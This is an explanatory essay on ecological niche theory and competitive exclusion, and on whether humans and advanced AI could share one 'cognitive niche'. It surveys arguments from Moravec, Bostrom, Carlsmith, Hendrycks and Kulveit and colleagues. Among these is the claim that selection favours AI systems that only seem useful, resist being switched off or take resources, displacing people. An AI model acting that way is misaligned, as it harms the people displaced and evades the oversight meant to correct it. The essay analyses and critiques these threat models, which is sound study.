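# Is there only one ecological niche for general intelligence?

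## What a niche is, and what "the cognitive niche" is

Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) borrow the ecological rule that two species that live in the same way on the same scarce resource cannot both last. If general intelligence, the ability to solve new problems across many domains, is one such way of living, then humans and advanced AI systems cannot share it indefinitely. Whether this follows depends on what ecologists mean by a niche and whether living by intelligence counts as one. Writers on human evolution have used the term "cognitive niche" since 1987.

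### The niche in ecology

The American zoologist Joseph Grinnell was one of the first ecologists to use the word "niche", by which he meant a habitat together with the habits that fit an animal to it. In 1917 he applied the word to the California thrasher, a bird of dense, dry scrub. The thrasher feeds on the ground under the bushes and escapes danger by shuffling from one thicket to the next, and its camouflage, short wings and strong legs suit it to that life. In 1927 the English ecologist Charles Elton put more emphasis on what an animal does than on where it lives. He used "niche" to mean an animal's place among other living things, above all what it eats and what eats it. In one of his examples, tawny owls fill the niche of birds that prey on mice and shrews in an oak wood, and kestrels fill it in open grassland.

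Hamilton (2025) observes in *Scaling the human niche* that on both views the niche is a feature of the environment. It can be empty, and different species can fill it in different places. Anyone who speaks of a niche "for" general intelligence is using the word in this older sense, in which a niche exists before anything occupies it.

In *Concluding Remarks*, Hutchinson (1957) reversed this and made the niche a property of the species. A species can survive and reproduce only between a lowest and a highest temperature, for example, and only within some range of a second variable, such as food size. Plotted on two axes at right angles, these four limits enclose a rectangle, and every point inside it is a state of the environment in which the species could persist indefinitely. (If the two variables affect each other, the region's sides are no longer straight.) A third variable turns the area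 into a volume, and an axis for every variable that matters to the species gives what Hutchinson called an "n-dimensional hypervolume". Justus (2019) describes this as the most influential definition of the niche in ecology.

The whole region is the species' fundamental niche, or what it could occupy if it had no competitors. The realized niche is what it occupies when competitors are present. It consists of the part of the fundamental niche that no competitor could occupy, plus whatever the species holds of the part that a competitor could also occupy.

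Suppose species A tolerates 5–30 °C and eats seeds of 2–8 mm, while species B tolerates 15–40 °C and eats seeds of 6–12 mm.

| | Temperature | Seed size | Area (°C × mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 5–30 °C | 2–8 mm | 25 × 6 = 150 |
| Species B | 15–40 °C | 6–12 mm | 25 × 6 = 150 |
| Shared | 15–30 °C | 6–8 mm | 15 × 2 = 30 |

Competition between the two species can remove either one only from the shared region, which is 20% of each niche. If A loses everywhere in that region, it still has the other 80%, which consists of all seeds smaller than 6 mm, and 6–8 mm seeds wherever the temperature is below 15 °C.

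Animals use up seeds but not temperature, so A and B lose nothing by both tolerating 20 °C. Seeds are a limiting resource if their scarcity holds down the number of birds or mice that eat them. Where 6–8 mm seeds are in surplus, both species can feed in the shared 20% without either displacing the other.

The 80% is a share of an abstract space, not of any actual place, and Hutchinson distinguished the two. A given wood or island may offer only a few of the combinations of conditions that a species could live with. On an island that stays at 20 °C and grows only 7 mm seeds, A has no refuge. If B is the better competitor under those conditions, A will die out there, even though it has most of its abstract niche to itself.

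One niche can also lie entirely inside another. For example, the niche of a species C that tolerates 10–25 °C and eats seeds of 3–6 mm would lie inside A's. Hutchinson distinguished two outcomes. If A is the better competitor throughout C's niche, eventually only A survives. If C is better in some part of it, both survive, with C in that part and A in the rest of its own niche. So a specialist can survive inside a generalist's niche only if it outcompetes the generalist in some part of it.

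Hutchinson acknowledged that the scheme treats every point inside the boundary as equally good, though most species do best in some middle region and poorly near the edges. He also acknowledged that it describes a single instant, so an animal that feeds by day and another that feeds by night appear in separate niches even if they eat the same food. Holt, in *Reflections on an essential but elusive ecological metaphor*, contrasts this 1957 version with one from 1978, in which each point has a population growth rate. That removes the first problem, since a species can then do well at one point and barely survive at another.

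### Competitive exclusion

In 1926 the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra showed mathematically that, under constant conditions, two species whose numbers are limited by the same resource cannot coexist in a limited system. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause then tested this with *Paramecium*, a single-celled freshwater organism, in experiments published in 1934 and 1935.

Gause grew *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* together in one set of cultures, renewing the water every day and keeping the food supply steady. *P. caudatum* led at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered, took more and more of the food, and drove it to extinction. This pair was like the seed-eaters on the island with one size of seed. Gause also paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, and both survived. *P. bursaria* fed on yeast that had settled near the bottom of the tube, while *P. caudatum* fed on bacteria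 in the liquid above. Hutchinson concluded from work of this kind that one of the two species inevitably dies out in a uniform environment, but that they can coexist if some parts of the environment favour one and other parts favour the other.

Justus points out that Gause's 1934 book made little use of the idea of a niche. Later ecologists were largely the ones who interpreted his test-tube experiments in terms of niches. The cultures were also deliberately artificial. Hutchinson compared such populations to analogue computers that an experimenter sets up to solve equations about competition, and judged that their agreement with the theory is at best qualitative.

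Evidence from the wild is harder to get, because ecologists can seldom watch species compete. One of the better cases in Hutchinson's paper concerns two small freshwater crustaceans of the British Isles. *Gammarus pulex* is common in England and most of mainland Scotland, while *Gammarus deubeni* lives in Ireland, Cornwall and most of the Scottish islands. *G. pulex* can multiply two or three times as fast, so it should replace *G. deubeni* in any limited body of water that suits both, but *G. deubeni* tolerates more salt and has a refuge in brackish water. The distribution of the two species fits this explanation. However, the zoologist who studied them could not explain why *G. deubeni* was missing from several suitable places that had no competitor.

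*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) gave the rule its best-known wording: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." Hardin said he chose these four words because each is ambiguous, and ecologists did not yet know the principle's exact limits. His longer statement concerns two populations that do not interbreed, live in the same territory, and occupy precisely the same niche, in Elton's sense of doing the same thing. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin added that in practice ecologists take this difference in growth for granted, because no two living things are ever exactly equal.

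To show why a tiny difference is enough, Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, from each in proportion to what he holds. This limit represents the finite food and shelter in any real environment. The depositor earning 2.01% eventually ends up with everything. If interest is annual and the two start with equal sums, he holds 99% of the money after about 47,000 years. A larger difference in rates would shorten the wait, but the argument works only if there is enough time and the same depositor keeps the advantage throughout. If the bank occasionally swapped the two rates, neither depositor would necessarily go broke.

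Hutchinson's version of the principle is more explicit about these requirements than Hardin's. The two species must share a resource that limits them both, and conditions must stay constant. He also restated the principle as the claim that species' realized niches do not overlap, however much their fundamental niches do. If that claim turned out to be false everywhere, he wrote, it would presumably mean that resources are never limiting in nature.

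Hardin acknowledged that no experimental result can refute the principle. If an ecologist brings two very similar species together and one dies out, the principle looks confirmed, but if both persist, the ecologist concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way and looks for the difference. Hardin answered that nobody can test Newton's first law alone either, because it concerns bodies with no force acting on them, and every real body has forces acting on it. Scientists test whole systems of ideas rather than single laws. This is a fair defence of the principle as theory, but ecologists still cannot use it to show that a new pair of populations are complete competitors. They have to establish that separately. How much two populations must differ to coexist is a further question, with its own mathematics.

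The principle also doesn't predict which species will survive. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. Hardin reports that one species always disappeared, but under some conditions the survivor varied, even though the experimenters held the environment as steady as they could.

### The cognitive niche

Humans fit these definitions awkwardly. Hamilton asks what the fundamental niche of the human species would be. One answer is the range of ways of life in Africa 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, among the populations from which modern humans came. Another is the present spread of people over the whole globe. If that spread includes Antarctic bases and the International Space Station, then people now use technology to live in conditions well outside the first range. The realized niche is then larger than the fundamental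 one, which the definitions do not allow. The problem arises because the human niche has kept growing for hundreds of thousands of years. Hamilton thinks the classic definitions still work for a particular human population at a particular time and place, but not for the long history of the species.

"The cognitive niche" is one attempt to explain what has driven that growth. The phrase comes from Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*. They began from the well-known fact that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which does better if it isn't eaten. The main exception is fruit, which many plants produce so that animals will spread their seeds. Prey and food plants have therefore evolved defences such as speed, armour, burrows and poisons. These defences are genetic, so they can change between generations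 but not within an individual's life. The animals that eat them are usually limited in the same way, because a new way of attacking also has to evolve, through small steps that are each useful. Attack and defence therefore change at similar speeds, and neither side gets far ahead.

On this account, humans broke the balance by putting together series of actions that their prey's ancestors had never faced, and fitting them to the situation. Tooby and DeVore called these "surprise" attacks. They listed foods that such attacks made available, including roots, nuts, bone marrow, shellfish, burrowing animals, fast animals that hunters must ambush, and plants that are poisonous until soaked or cooked.

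The attacks depend on a particular kind of intelligence, the ability to build a mental model of what causes what and use it to judge an action before taking it. Tooby and DeVore insisted that "behavioral flexibility" is too weak a description. An animal could do endlessly many things next, and most of them are useless or harmful, so an animal that merely varied its behaviour would mostly vary it for the worse. A causal model lets the animal pick out the actions likely to help.

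Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, took up the idea to answer an old puzzle. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it could not explain human intelligence, because foragers had no use for abstract thought. Pinker replied that foraging takes a great deal of thought, and illustrated this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunting armadillos.

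An armadillo lives several feet underground, in a burrow that can run for many yards and has several exits. The hunters know a burrow is occupied when a certain cloud of insects hangs over the entrance. At the entrance they light a crust from old termite nests, which burns slowly with heavy smoke, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other exits, which they seal with earth. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for movement and dig. Once, after several holes had missed, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it while the others listened for the knot hitting the walls. He marked the spot, pulled out the vine and laid it along the ground to measure the distance. They dug where they had heard the knot and found the animal, already suffocated.

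A deep burrow with several exits protects an armadillo from a predator that digs or waits at the hole, but not from the smoke and the vine. Armadillos could evolve a defence against these only over many generations. Pinker made the general point that humans develop their methods of attack in real time, while other organisms can develop defences only in evolutionary time. Both accounts connect this difference with the animal extinctions that followed when humans first spread into new regions.

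Besides reasoning, Pinker names two other abilities that humans have to an unusual degree, cooperation with non-relatives and language with a grammar, and he argues that each of the three makes the others more valuable. People can share know-how without losing it, as when someone teaches another person to fish, and language makes this sharing easy. Know-how therefore gives people something to exchange and a reason to cooperate. Tooby and DeVore had similarly argued that one person's discovery can benefit that person's relatives and descendants for generations, which helps to offset the risk of exploring. They describe culture as the passing on of information that people need to live in a particular place and society.

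If the theory is right, this also explains why humans live almost everywhere on land. The Inuit may have evolved some bodily adaptations to the Arctic, but Pinker argues that they rely far more on parkas, kayaks, igloos and harpoons to live there. He therefore describes the cognitive niche as the opportunity that any environment offers to an animal able to work out what causes what in it. An ordinary niche, by contrast, is a range of temperatures, altitudes and the like, or a particular set of other organisms. Pinker calls this use of "niche" a "loose extension" of the biological concept, so one could object that the term is a metaphor.

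Both accounts offer the same explanation for why other animals did not evolve humanlike intelligence, despite its usefulness. Intelligence has serious drawbacks, since a large brain needs a lot of energy and a large head makes birth dangerous, but the ancestors of humans happened to have traits that made it worthwhile. Causal knowledge is of little use without hands that can act on it, and walking on two legs left the hands free to carry materials to one place and put them together. Group living let individuals learn from one another, and Tooby and DeVore suggest that its absence may have held back orangutans and gibbons. Meat supplied concentrated food for the brain, and Pinker adds that catching prey favored cleverness.

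This account of how human intelligence evolved is a hypothesis. Pinker concedes that there may be no precise answer to why it evolved in this line and at this time, because there is only one such species and so nothing to compare statistically. As indirect support, he notes that across animal species, greater intelligence goes with larger brains, meat-eating, bigger groups and longer childhoods. He also offers a testable prediction that genes affecting mainly intelligence, language or social behaviour will show signs of past selection in the human line. By 2010 he could name a handful that seemed to. Such findings would count against the view that human abilities came from one lucky mutation or from culture alone. They would not show that the contest with prey was the cause, because the theory that people evolved intelligence by outwitting one another predicts selection on many of the same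 genes.

This theory is mostly about an arms race between humans and the species they eat. Competitive exclusion applies only to competition between species that eat the same food, and that difference matters for the question about AI. Tooby and DeVore briefly discussed this second kind of competition in a passage about the human past. They wrote that entering the cognitive niche is a matter of degree and took several million years. As early human relatives grew more intelligent, they could use new foods and habitats, and between two and three million years ago they split into several specialists, perhaps one living on meat and another on underground roots and tubers. The split ended when one branch had moved far enough into the cognitive niche that its general problem-solving beat each specialist's particular methods. Tooby and DeVore did not say which branch that was, or which food or territory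 the specialists lost to it.

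## The case that only one lineage can hold the niche

In Tooby and DeVore's account, several specialists lived alongside one another until one branch became general enough to outcompete the others. Two earlier writers on human evolution, Ernst Mayr and Milford Wolpoff, went further and argued that there was never room for a second tool-using species. Writers on AI have made similar arguments, though they usually draw less on ecology. The competitors in both sets of arguments are lineages, or lines of descent. A lineage can be a biological species or a series of AI systems that people or machines make by copying and modifying earlier ones.

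### The single-species hypothesis

By 1950 anatomists had given the fossils of early human relatives many species and genus names. Mayr, an ornithologist and one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory, told a conference at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, that most of these names were mistaken. In the published version, *Taxonomic Categories in Fossil Hominids* (1950), he acknowledged that he had no first-hand knowledge of the field and was writing as a specialist in classification. He proposed instead that there had been three species, all in the genus *Homo*, and that each had turned into the next (Tattersall, 2015, *The Most Momentous Year in the History of Paleoanthropology*). The first was the australopiths, small-brained upright walkers from Africa, the second was *Homo erectus*, and the third was *Homo sapiens*, in which he included the Neanderthals.

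Successful families of mammals usually split into many species, so Mayr had to explain why the human family had not. He answered that humans had "specialized in despecialization". They occupy more niches than any other known animal, and if one species already fills every niche open to a *Homo*-like creature, a second cannot split off from it. He added that humans seem to be "particularly intolerant of competitors", citing as one example the elimination of the Neanderthals by the Cro-Magnons, the modern humans who moved into Europe.

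Only the remark about intolerance bears directly on AI. A lack of empty niches may stop a species from splitting, because a new branch needs a way of living that the old one has not taken. But it does not stop a competitor that arose by another route, as AI does, from moving in. The question for AI is what happens after that, and Mayr's evidence on it was weak. He classified Neanderthals and Cro-Magnons as the same species, so his example did not show one species excluding another. Tattersall also points out that nobody at the conference suggested that intolerance of competitors might be unique to *Homo sapiens*. If it is, we can infer little from it about earlier human relatives, and it gives no reason to expect the same of machines.

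The anthropologist Wolpoff attributed exclusion to competition between species that have culture, not to temperament. In his account of the idea's history, Franz Weidenreich first proposed a single species in the 1940s, and Mayr first applied Gause's principle of competitive exclusion to the classification of human relatives. Wolpoff believes he coined the phrase "single species hypothesis" in 1968. He meant it to describe the "most likely consequence" of this competition, which is a weaker claim than a law.

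He developed the argument in 1971. It starts from the idea that culture is the human way of adapting. People can take up a new food by learning a technique, so culture widens the niche without a fixed limit. If two species with culture live in the same region, each can learn to use whatever the other uses, so they come to depend on the same resources. By competitive exclusion, one of them then dies out.

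By 1971, most authors already accepted that only one human species had lived at any one time in the more recent part of the fossil record. Wolpoff wanted to extend this to the whole record, so he had to show that the earliest human relatives had culture too. He argued that walking on two legs was an advantage because it left the hands free to carry a tool or weapon at all times. If that is right, any relative that walked upright already relied on tools. He also reasoned that if human relatives in the early Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, already had long childhoods for learning, selection for learning must have begun earlier.

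Both inferences are indirect. An animal might walk upright for other reasons, and tools simple enough to leave no trace might not widen its niche by much. Fossils have since refuted the hypothesis for early human relatives, and Winterhalder questioned its ecological basis in *Hominid paleoecology and competitive exclusion* (1981). But the failed prediction shows only that some step in the argument was wrong for those species. If that step was the claim that they all had enough culture, the argument might still hold for more capable competitors.

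### How generality removes the refuge

A weaker competitor normally survives in some part of its niche that the stronger one cannot enter. For example, Hutchinson discussed two British crustaceans, one of which survives in brackish water because its faster-breeding rival tolerates less salt. Wolpoff's argument implies that culture would remove such refuges, since a rival with culture can learn to live in places where it could not survive with its body alone.

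The two imaginary seed-eaters from the discussion of Hutchinson show how quickly this can happen. Without tools, each has 80% of its niche to itself. Suppose both learn to keep warm, keep cool, and crack or gather seeds of new sizes.

| | Species A | Species B | Shared region | Shared part of each niche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5–30 °C, 2–8 mm | 15–40 °C, 6–12 mm | 15–30 °C, 6–8 mm | 30 of 150 (20%) |
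| Each goes halfway to the other's limits | 5–35 °C, 2–10 mm | 10–40 °C, 4–12 mm | 10–35 °C, 4–10 mm | 150 of 240 (62.5%) |
| Each reaches the other's limits | 5–40 °C, 2–12 mm | 5–40 °C, 2–12 mm | 5–40 °C, 2–12 mm | 350 of 350 (100%) |

In the last row, each species can live in more than twice as many combinations of conditions as before, but it shares all of them with the other. A is just as badly off if only B learns, because B's niche grows to 350 and contains all of A's, which stays at 150. This second case is closer to what people fear from AI, where one side's abilities spread much faster than the other's.

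Among animals, a generalist tends to do each job less well than a specialist because of trade-offs. A beak strong enough for 12 mm seeds, for example, is likely to be clumsy with 2 mm ones. Tools weaken the trade-off, because a person can put down a hammer and pick up a needle. Software might weaken it further, if one system can load whatever skill a task requires.

By Hutchinson's rule, A survives even when its niche lies entirely inside B's, as long as A is the better competitor in some part of it, such as small seeds in cold places. To eliminate A, the generalist B must therefore outcompete it everywhere A can live.

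### Superior competitors and second species

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with a competing species in his book *Robot*. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes the passage, which begins with a general rule: "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Moravec's example is the meeting of North and South American mammals after the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents. By his account, northern placental mammals had slightly more effective metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems than the southern marsupials, and eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years. This fits Hardin's example of the two bank depositors, where a slight advantage is also enough. The history was less one-sided than Moravec's summary suggests, because opossums, which are marsupials, spread north and still live in North America.

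Moravec then described how robots could do the same to people without attacking them. In a completely free market, industries run by robots would compete with one another for "matter, energy, and space", pushing up prices until people could no longer afford necessities. He thought there was "probably some breathing room", because real markets are not completely free. Governments could tax the robot industries and use the money to support people very comfortably, perhaps for a long time.

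Moravec's mechanism is close to what ecologists call competition for a limiting resource, though he does not mention a niche here. A data centre and a household have little in common, but both need electricity and land, and if the data centre's owner can always pay more, the household goes without. Competitors such as robots and people can therefore differ in most respects and still exclude one another, provided that the same scarce resource limits them both.

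In a passage from his 2014 book, reproduced on the website organism.earth, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest biological species capable of starting a technological civilization. He calls this "a niche we filled because we got there first", and says that humans are not optimally adapted to it. He is using "niche" in Grinnell's and Elton's sense, and his remark implies that something better suited to it is possible. But a better-suited newcomer would not necessarily take over, because the population that establishes itself first can keep the other out, which ecologists call a priority effect. Humans already control the land, the power stations and the law, so even if there is room for only one lineage, it could be ours.

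Bostrom's main argument, in *Superintelligence*, does not depend on the niche. It compares humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Human fate would likewise come to depend on what a superintelligent machine did. Gorillas are a case of unequal power more than of competitive exclusion, since people rarely want the leaves and stems that gorillas eat, though they do clear the forest where these grow. Gorillas also still exist, so the comparison supports a claim about who would be in control but does not directly support the claim that only one lineage would survive.

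The same is true of what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the "second species" argument. The only premise of his 2024 version is that artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is that this is scary. Carlsmith says the argument is "very far from airtight logic", and he uses it mainly to prompt an intuition, such as that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He notes that one obvious difference from meeting aliens is that people get to build the newcomers. He also regrets that the comparison presents AIs only as competitors, when a new kind of mind might also be a fellow creature.

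AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) gives a longer version, where "x-risk" means a threat to humanity's existence or future. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it, which the page attributes to humans' greater cognitive abilities. It argues that humans would lose control over the future if another "species" surpassed them in those abilities, and that AI will be such a species.

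The page also lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. Elephants and moths compete for almost nothing, so the example shows that greater intelligence does not displace others unless both sides need the same scarce resource. Another objection is that humans may owe their dominance to culture rather than individual intelligence. This weakens the comparison between one human brain and one machine, but it may not reassure anyone about large numbers of AI systems that can share what they learn.

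AI Impacts also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose wording is the closest to Hardin's. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it, and he was referring to being the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". Dominance is a rank that only one species can hold by definition, but holding it does not by itself cause the others to die out. Altman's point therefore supports exclusion only if the dominant species uses its position to take what the other needs.

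### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will apply to AI. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. Web browsers, for example, meet them. Developers kept and copied features that attracted users, Chrome spread, and Internet Explorer was discontinued in 2022. AI systems would meet them too, since companies build new models from old ones and users abandon those that work less well.

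Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how widely a system spreads. A system can spread by being useful, but also by merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, or gaining control of resources. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job has often behaved selfishly.

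Hendrycks then compares AI systems with humans. Computer processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so all else being equal, an AI could do about 11 days of thinking in one second. A person takes nine months to be born and around 20 years to train, whereas a program can copy itself exactly. People can keep up only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, but AI systems might maintain millions. He concludes that "no matter the dimension", AI systems will be more capable and fitter than humans, often vastly so. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the claim.

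The figure of 11 days warrants caution because a processor's steps are much simpler than thoughts, and current AI models need an enormous number of these steps to produce a single word. The advantage in copying is harder to dispute.

Higher fitness is also not enough for exclusion. Mice breed much faster than elephants but haven't displaced them. In Hardin's example, the depositor with the higher interest rate takes everything only because the bank limits the two depositors' combined savings. Without the limit, both would grow richer forever. Hendrycks's comparison gives reasons to think that AI would have the higher rate, but exclusion also requires a shared limit, which the comparison doesn't provide. The closest thing to one in his scenario is competition for roles, in which companies and armies give each task to whoever does it best, so a company that insisted on using people would lose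 to one that didn't.

Hendrycks argues more fully than the other authors that nothing would protect the losers. People help those who may help them in return, but he thinks AI systems far more capable than humans would gain little from such exchanges, just as people gain little from cooperating with ravens. Animals help their relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Cooperative groups can outcompete selfish ones, but a group of only AI systems would outcompete a mixed group unless the humans in it contributed something. Moral AI systems might spare people, but only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans, and the systems act on them. For similar reasons, he expects selection to work against AI systems that depend heavily on people.

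This argument describes what selection would do if no one intervened. Hendrycks also says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition, and he proposes ways to make selfish systems less successful. He is therefore warning about a tendency and does not claim that humans are bound to lose.

### Replacement without conflict

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar danger without assuming that any AI system seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to keep them running. In the United States, payment for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and people spend most of what they earn on things they want. If machines become more competitive than people at work, decision-making, art and companionship, organisations that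 switch to machines will outcompete those that keep using people. People will lose influence as their work matters less.

Earlier machines also took work from people, but left them other work to do. When calculators took over arithmetic, someone still had to decide which sums to do and what the answers meant. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because the same technology could take over both the calculation and the judgement about when to use it. AI would then already be able to fill any new role a person moved into, or would soon learn to. This is like species B learning to eat the seeds that only A used to eat.

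One weakness of the comparison is that a seed can feed only one animal, while the number of jobs in an economy is not fixed, and one worker's job need not come at another's expense. Losing a job threatens someone's survival only if they have no other source of income and the things they need become scarce or expensive.

Kulveit and colleagues describe outcomes on both sides of that line. In "relative disempowerment," people stay rich or become richer through investments or government payments, but their share of influence shrinks. That would be a serious loss, but it is not competitive exclusion, because humans would still be there. In "absolute disempowerment," AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people cannot afford basic necessities even though the economy is producing more than ever. This resembles Moravec's argument, but Moravec thought governments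 could hold off the effects of prices for a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have less reason to help once they can get their tax revenue from AI profits.

### The premises of the argument

Of all these authors, only Mayr and Wolpoff rest their case on a niche. Bostrom uses the word in passing, and Moravec argues from competition between species without it. Carlsmith and AI Impacts argue from superior power, Hendrycks from fitness, and Kulveit and colleagues from economic competition. Their arguments can nevertheless support one another, and the strongest version of the single-niche view combines them:

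1. **Full overlap.** General intelligence lets a lineage learn to use whatever another generally intelligent lineage uses, so in the end the same things limit both.
2. **Scarcity.** At least one of the things that both need is a limiting resource.
3. **Lasting advantage.** One lineage is better at getting or using what is scarce, wherever the two meet, and stays better for long enough to displace the other.
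4. **No offset.** Neither lineage's usefulness to the other, nor any law or deliberate restraint, makes up for the weaker one's disadvantage.

If all four are true, only one lineage will remain. The writers on AI differ in how much they say about each.

| | Full overlap | Scarcity | Lasting advantage | No offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, in Joy | Not argued | Matter, energy and space | Superior robots | Government support could delay the outcome |
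| AI Impacts | Not argued | Land, in the comparison with animals | Greater cognitive abilities | Not argued |
| Hendrycks | AI better at essentially any task | Mainly competition for roles | Speed, copying and learning | Reciprocity, kinship and morality fail, though coordination might work |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI able to fill almost every social function | Land, energy and raw materials | Lower costs, copying and constant work | Institutions no longer need people |

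People who think humans and AI would occupy different niches deny full overlap, as do people who regard "the cognitive niche" as a metaphor. If the phrase names an ability rather than a set of conditions and resources, two lineages can share the ability without being limited by the same things. The fossil record is also relevant to the premise of full overlap, since it shows whether early human relatives with tools excluded one another.

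The scarcity premise depends on whether the competition is over knowledge or over the physical resources that thinking and living require. Many people can use the same idea at once, but fuel that one person burns is no longer available to anyone else.

Exclusion also doesn't require full overlap. Two lineages that differ a little may still be unable to coexist if one has a large enough advantage. The smaller that advantage is, the less they need to differ for the weaker one to survive.

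The last premise is that humans and AI would be competitors. Hendrycks's comparison with ravens assumes that people will have almost nothing to offer. As long as AI systems rely on people to build chips, run power stations and repair machines, a lineage that drove humans out would also harm itself.

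## The case that humans and AI would occupy different niches

The case for different niches starts from the physical differences between humans and AI, whereas the single-niche argument assumes that general intelligence would lead both to depend on the same things. People breathe air and eat other living things, while AI systems are programs running on chips that need electricity. Ecologists use the term niche partitioning when competitors coexist by using different resources, places or times, and humans and AI look easier to separate in this way than most competitors.

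### What people and machines can live with

The table compares people and AI systems on eight of Hutchinson's axes, treating an AI system's hardware as its body.

| Axis | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Body must stay near 37 °C, though clothes and shelter help | Data centres usually supply air at about 18–27 °C, but chips can run at 80 °C |
| Oxygen | Essential at every moment | None needed |
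| Water | A few litres a day to drink, and far more to grow food | None needed by the chips, though many data centres use it for cooling |
| Food | About 2,000–2,500 kilocalories a day, or roughly 100 watts | None needed |
| Electricity | Not needed for survival, though cities rely on it | Essential, with one high-end AI chip drawing 700 watts or more |
| Chips | None needed | Essential, and they wear out |
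| Radiation | About 4–5 gray kills half of those exposed, without treatment | Many ordinary chips survive several times that dose, though stray particles cause errors |
| Location | Land with breathable air and a supply of food | Anywhere with power, cooling and a data link |

Humans and AI systems overlap most in temperature, because operators keep most data centres about as warm as an office. Several other resources are essential to one but not the other, so each can exist in places where the other cannot. Microsoft ran servers for two years in a nitrogen-filled cylinder on the seabed off Orkney, where a person would suffocate within minutes. People can live in a farming village without electricity, but an AI system could not run there.

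The shared region also shrinks quickly as the number of axes grows. If two species' ranges overlapped by half on each of eight independent axes, the shared region would be 1/256 of each niche.

But adding axes on which humans and AI differ can shrink that percentage even if those axes don't affect competition. The two could also meet often even if the percentage is small. Almost every large city has air, water, food, electricity and chips, so most cities lie inside the shared region.

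Different tolerances help two competitors coexist only if they lead the competitors to use different places or resources. Cattle eat grass and people eat bread, but a farmer who turns a wheat field into pasture grows less wheat. Food and electricity are even less alike, yet both can come from sunlight on the same field, and the crops lose whatever light the solar panels absorb.

### Bardi's treeline

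The chemist Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, applies this reasoning to AI more explicitly than anyone else. The essay is speculative, and he credits it to himself "with Claude", an AI system. Bardi accepts competitive exclusion. He counts at least five human species alive 50,000 years ago and thinks the others died out because their niches overlapped too much with ours. He also thinks AI would win a direct contest for land. Humans could be "paneled out" without any fighting, as solar panels took over farmland.

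Bardi argues that humans and AI could divide the Earth much as trees and grass divide a mountain. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above the treeline the cold hampers the movement of nutrients between a tree's roots and leaves, so grass grows there without trees. Both use the same sunlight but survive in different places. His reason is that solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and worse in rainforests, monsoon regions, cloudy coasts and latitudes above about 60°. He estimates that 30–40% of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for people.

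Bardi expects most AI systems to leave the remaining land too and move to satellites, because sunlight is more plentiful in orbit. A panel there receives 1,360 watts per square metre, without night or clouds, while the best sites on Earth average about 200. He acknowledges that hardware in space is hard to cool, that radiation damages it, and that the machines would still need minerals from Earth, the Moon or asteroids, but he thinks engineers or the machines themselves could solve these problems.

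The comparison fails in an important way because solar panels work in cloudy places, whereas trees can't live above the treeline. Germany gets far less sun than the Sahara but is still one of the world's largest producers of solar power. An owner deciding whether to put solar panels on a field considers whether the electricity will pay for the panels and the land, which it may do even if there are better sites elsewhere.

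Bardi concedes that the 30–40% of land people use could still carry panels, but argues that because panels and data centres need scarce minerals, AI systems would put their limited hardware where the sun is strongest. That is a good reason to fill the deserts first. At Bardi's 200 watts per square metre, panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would yield about 360 terawatts if they covered the whole Sahara. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. If AI systems started at 20 terawatts and doubled their use every three years, they would fill the Sahara in less than 13 years. After that, less sunny land might be worth taking unless expanding into space had become cheaper.

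Even if the line held, people who now live on its sunny side, in places such as Egypt and Arizona, would have to compete for their land. Bardi also expects AI to mine most of the minerals that remain on Earth, which would leave a smaller human population with less technology than today. Ecologists would count that as coexistence, but many people would regard it as a disaster.

### Different kinds of mind

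Other writers base the separation on minds instead of bodies. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected to the idea that intelligence is a ladder on which AI will climb past humans. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly saw human intelligence as one very specific type, "stuck in the corner" of the space of possible minds.

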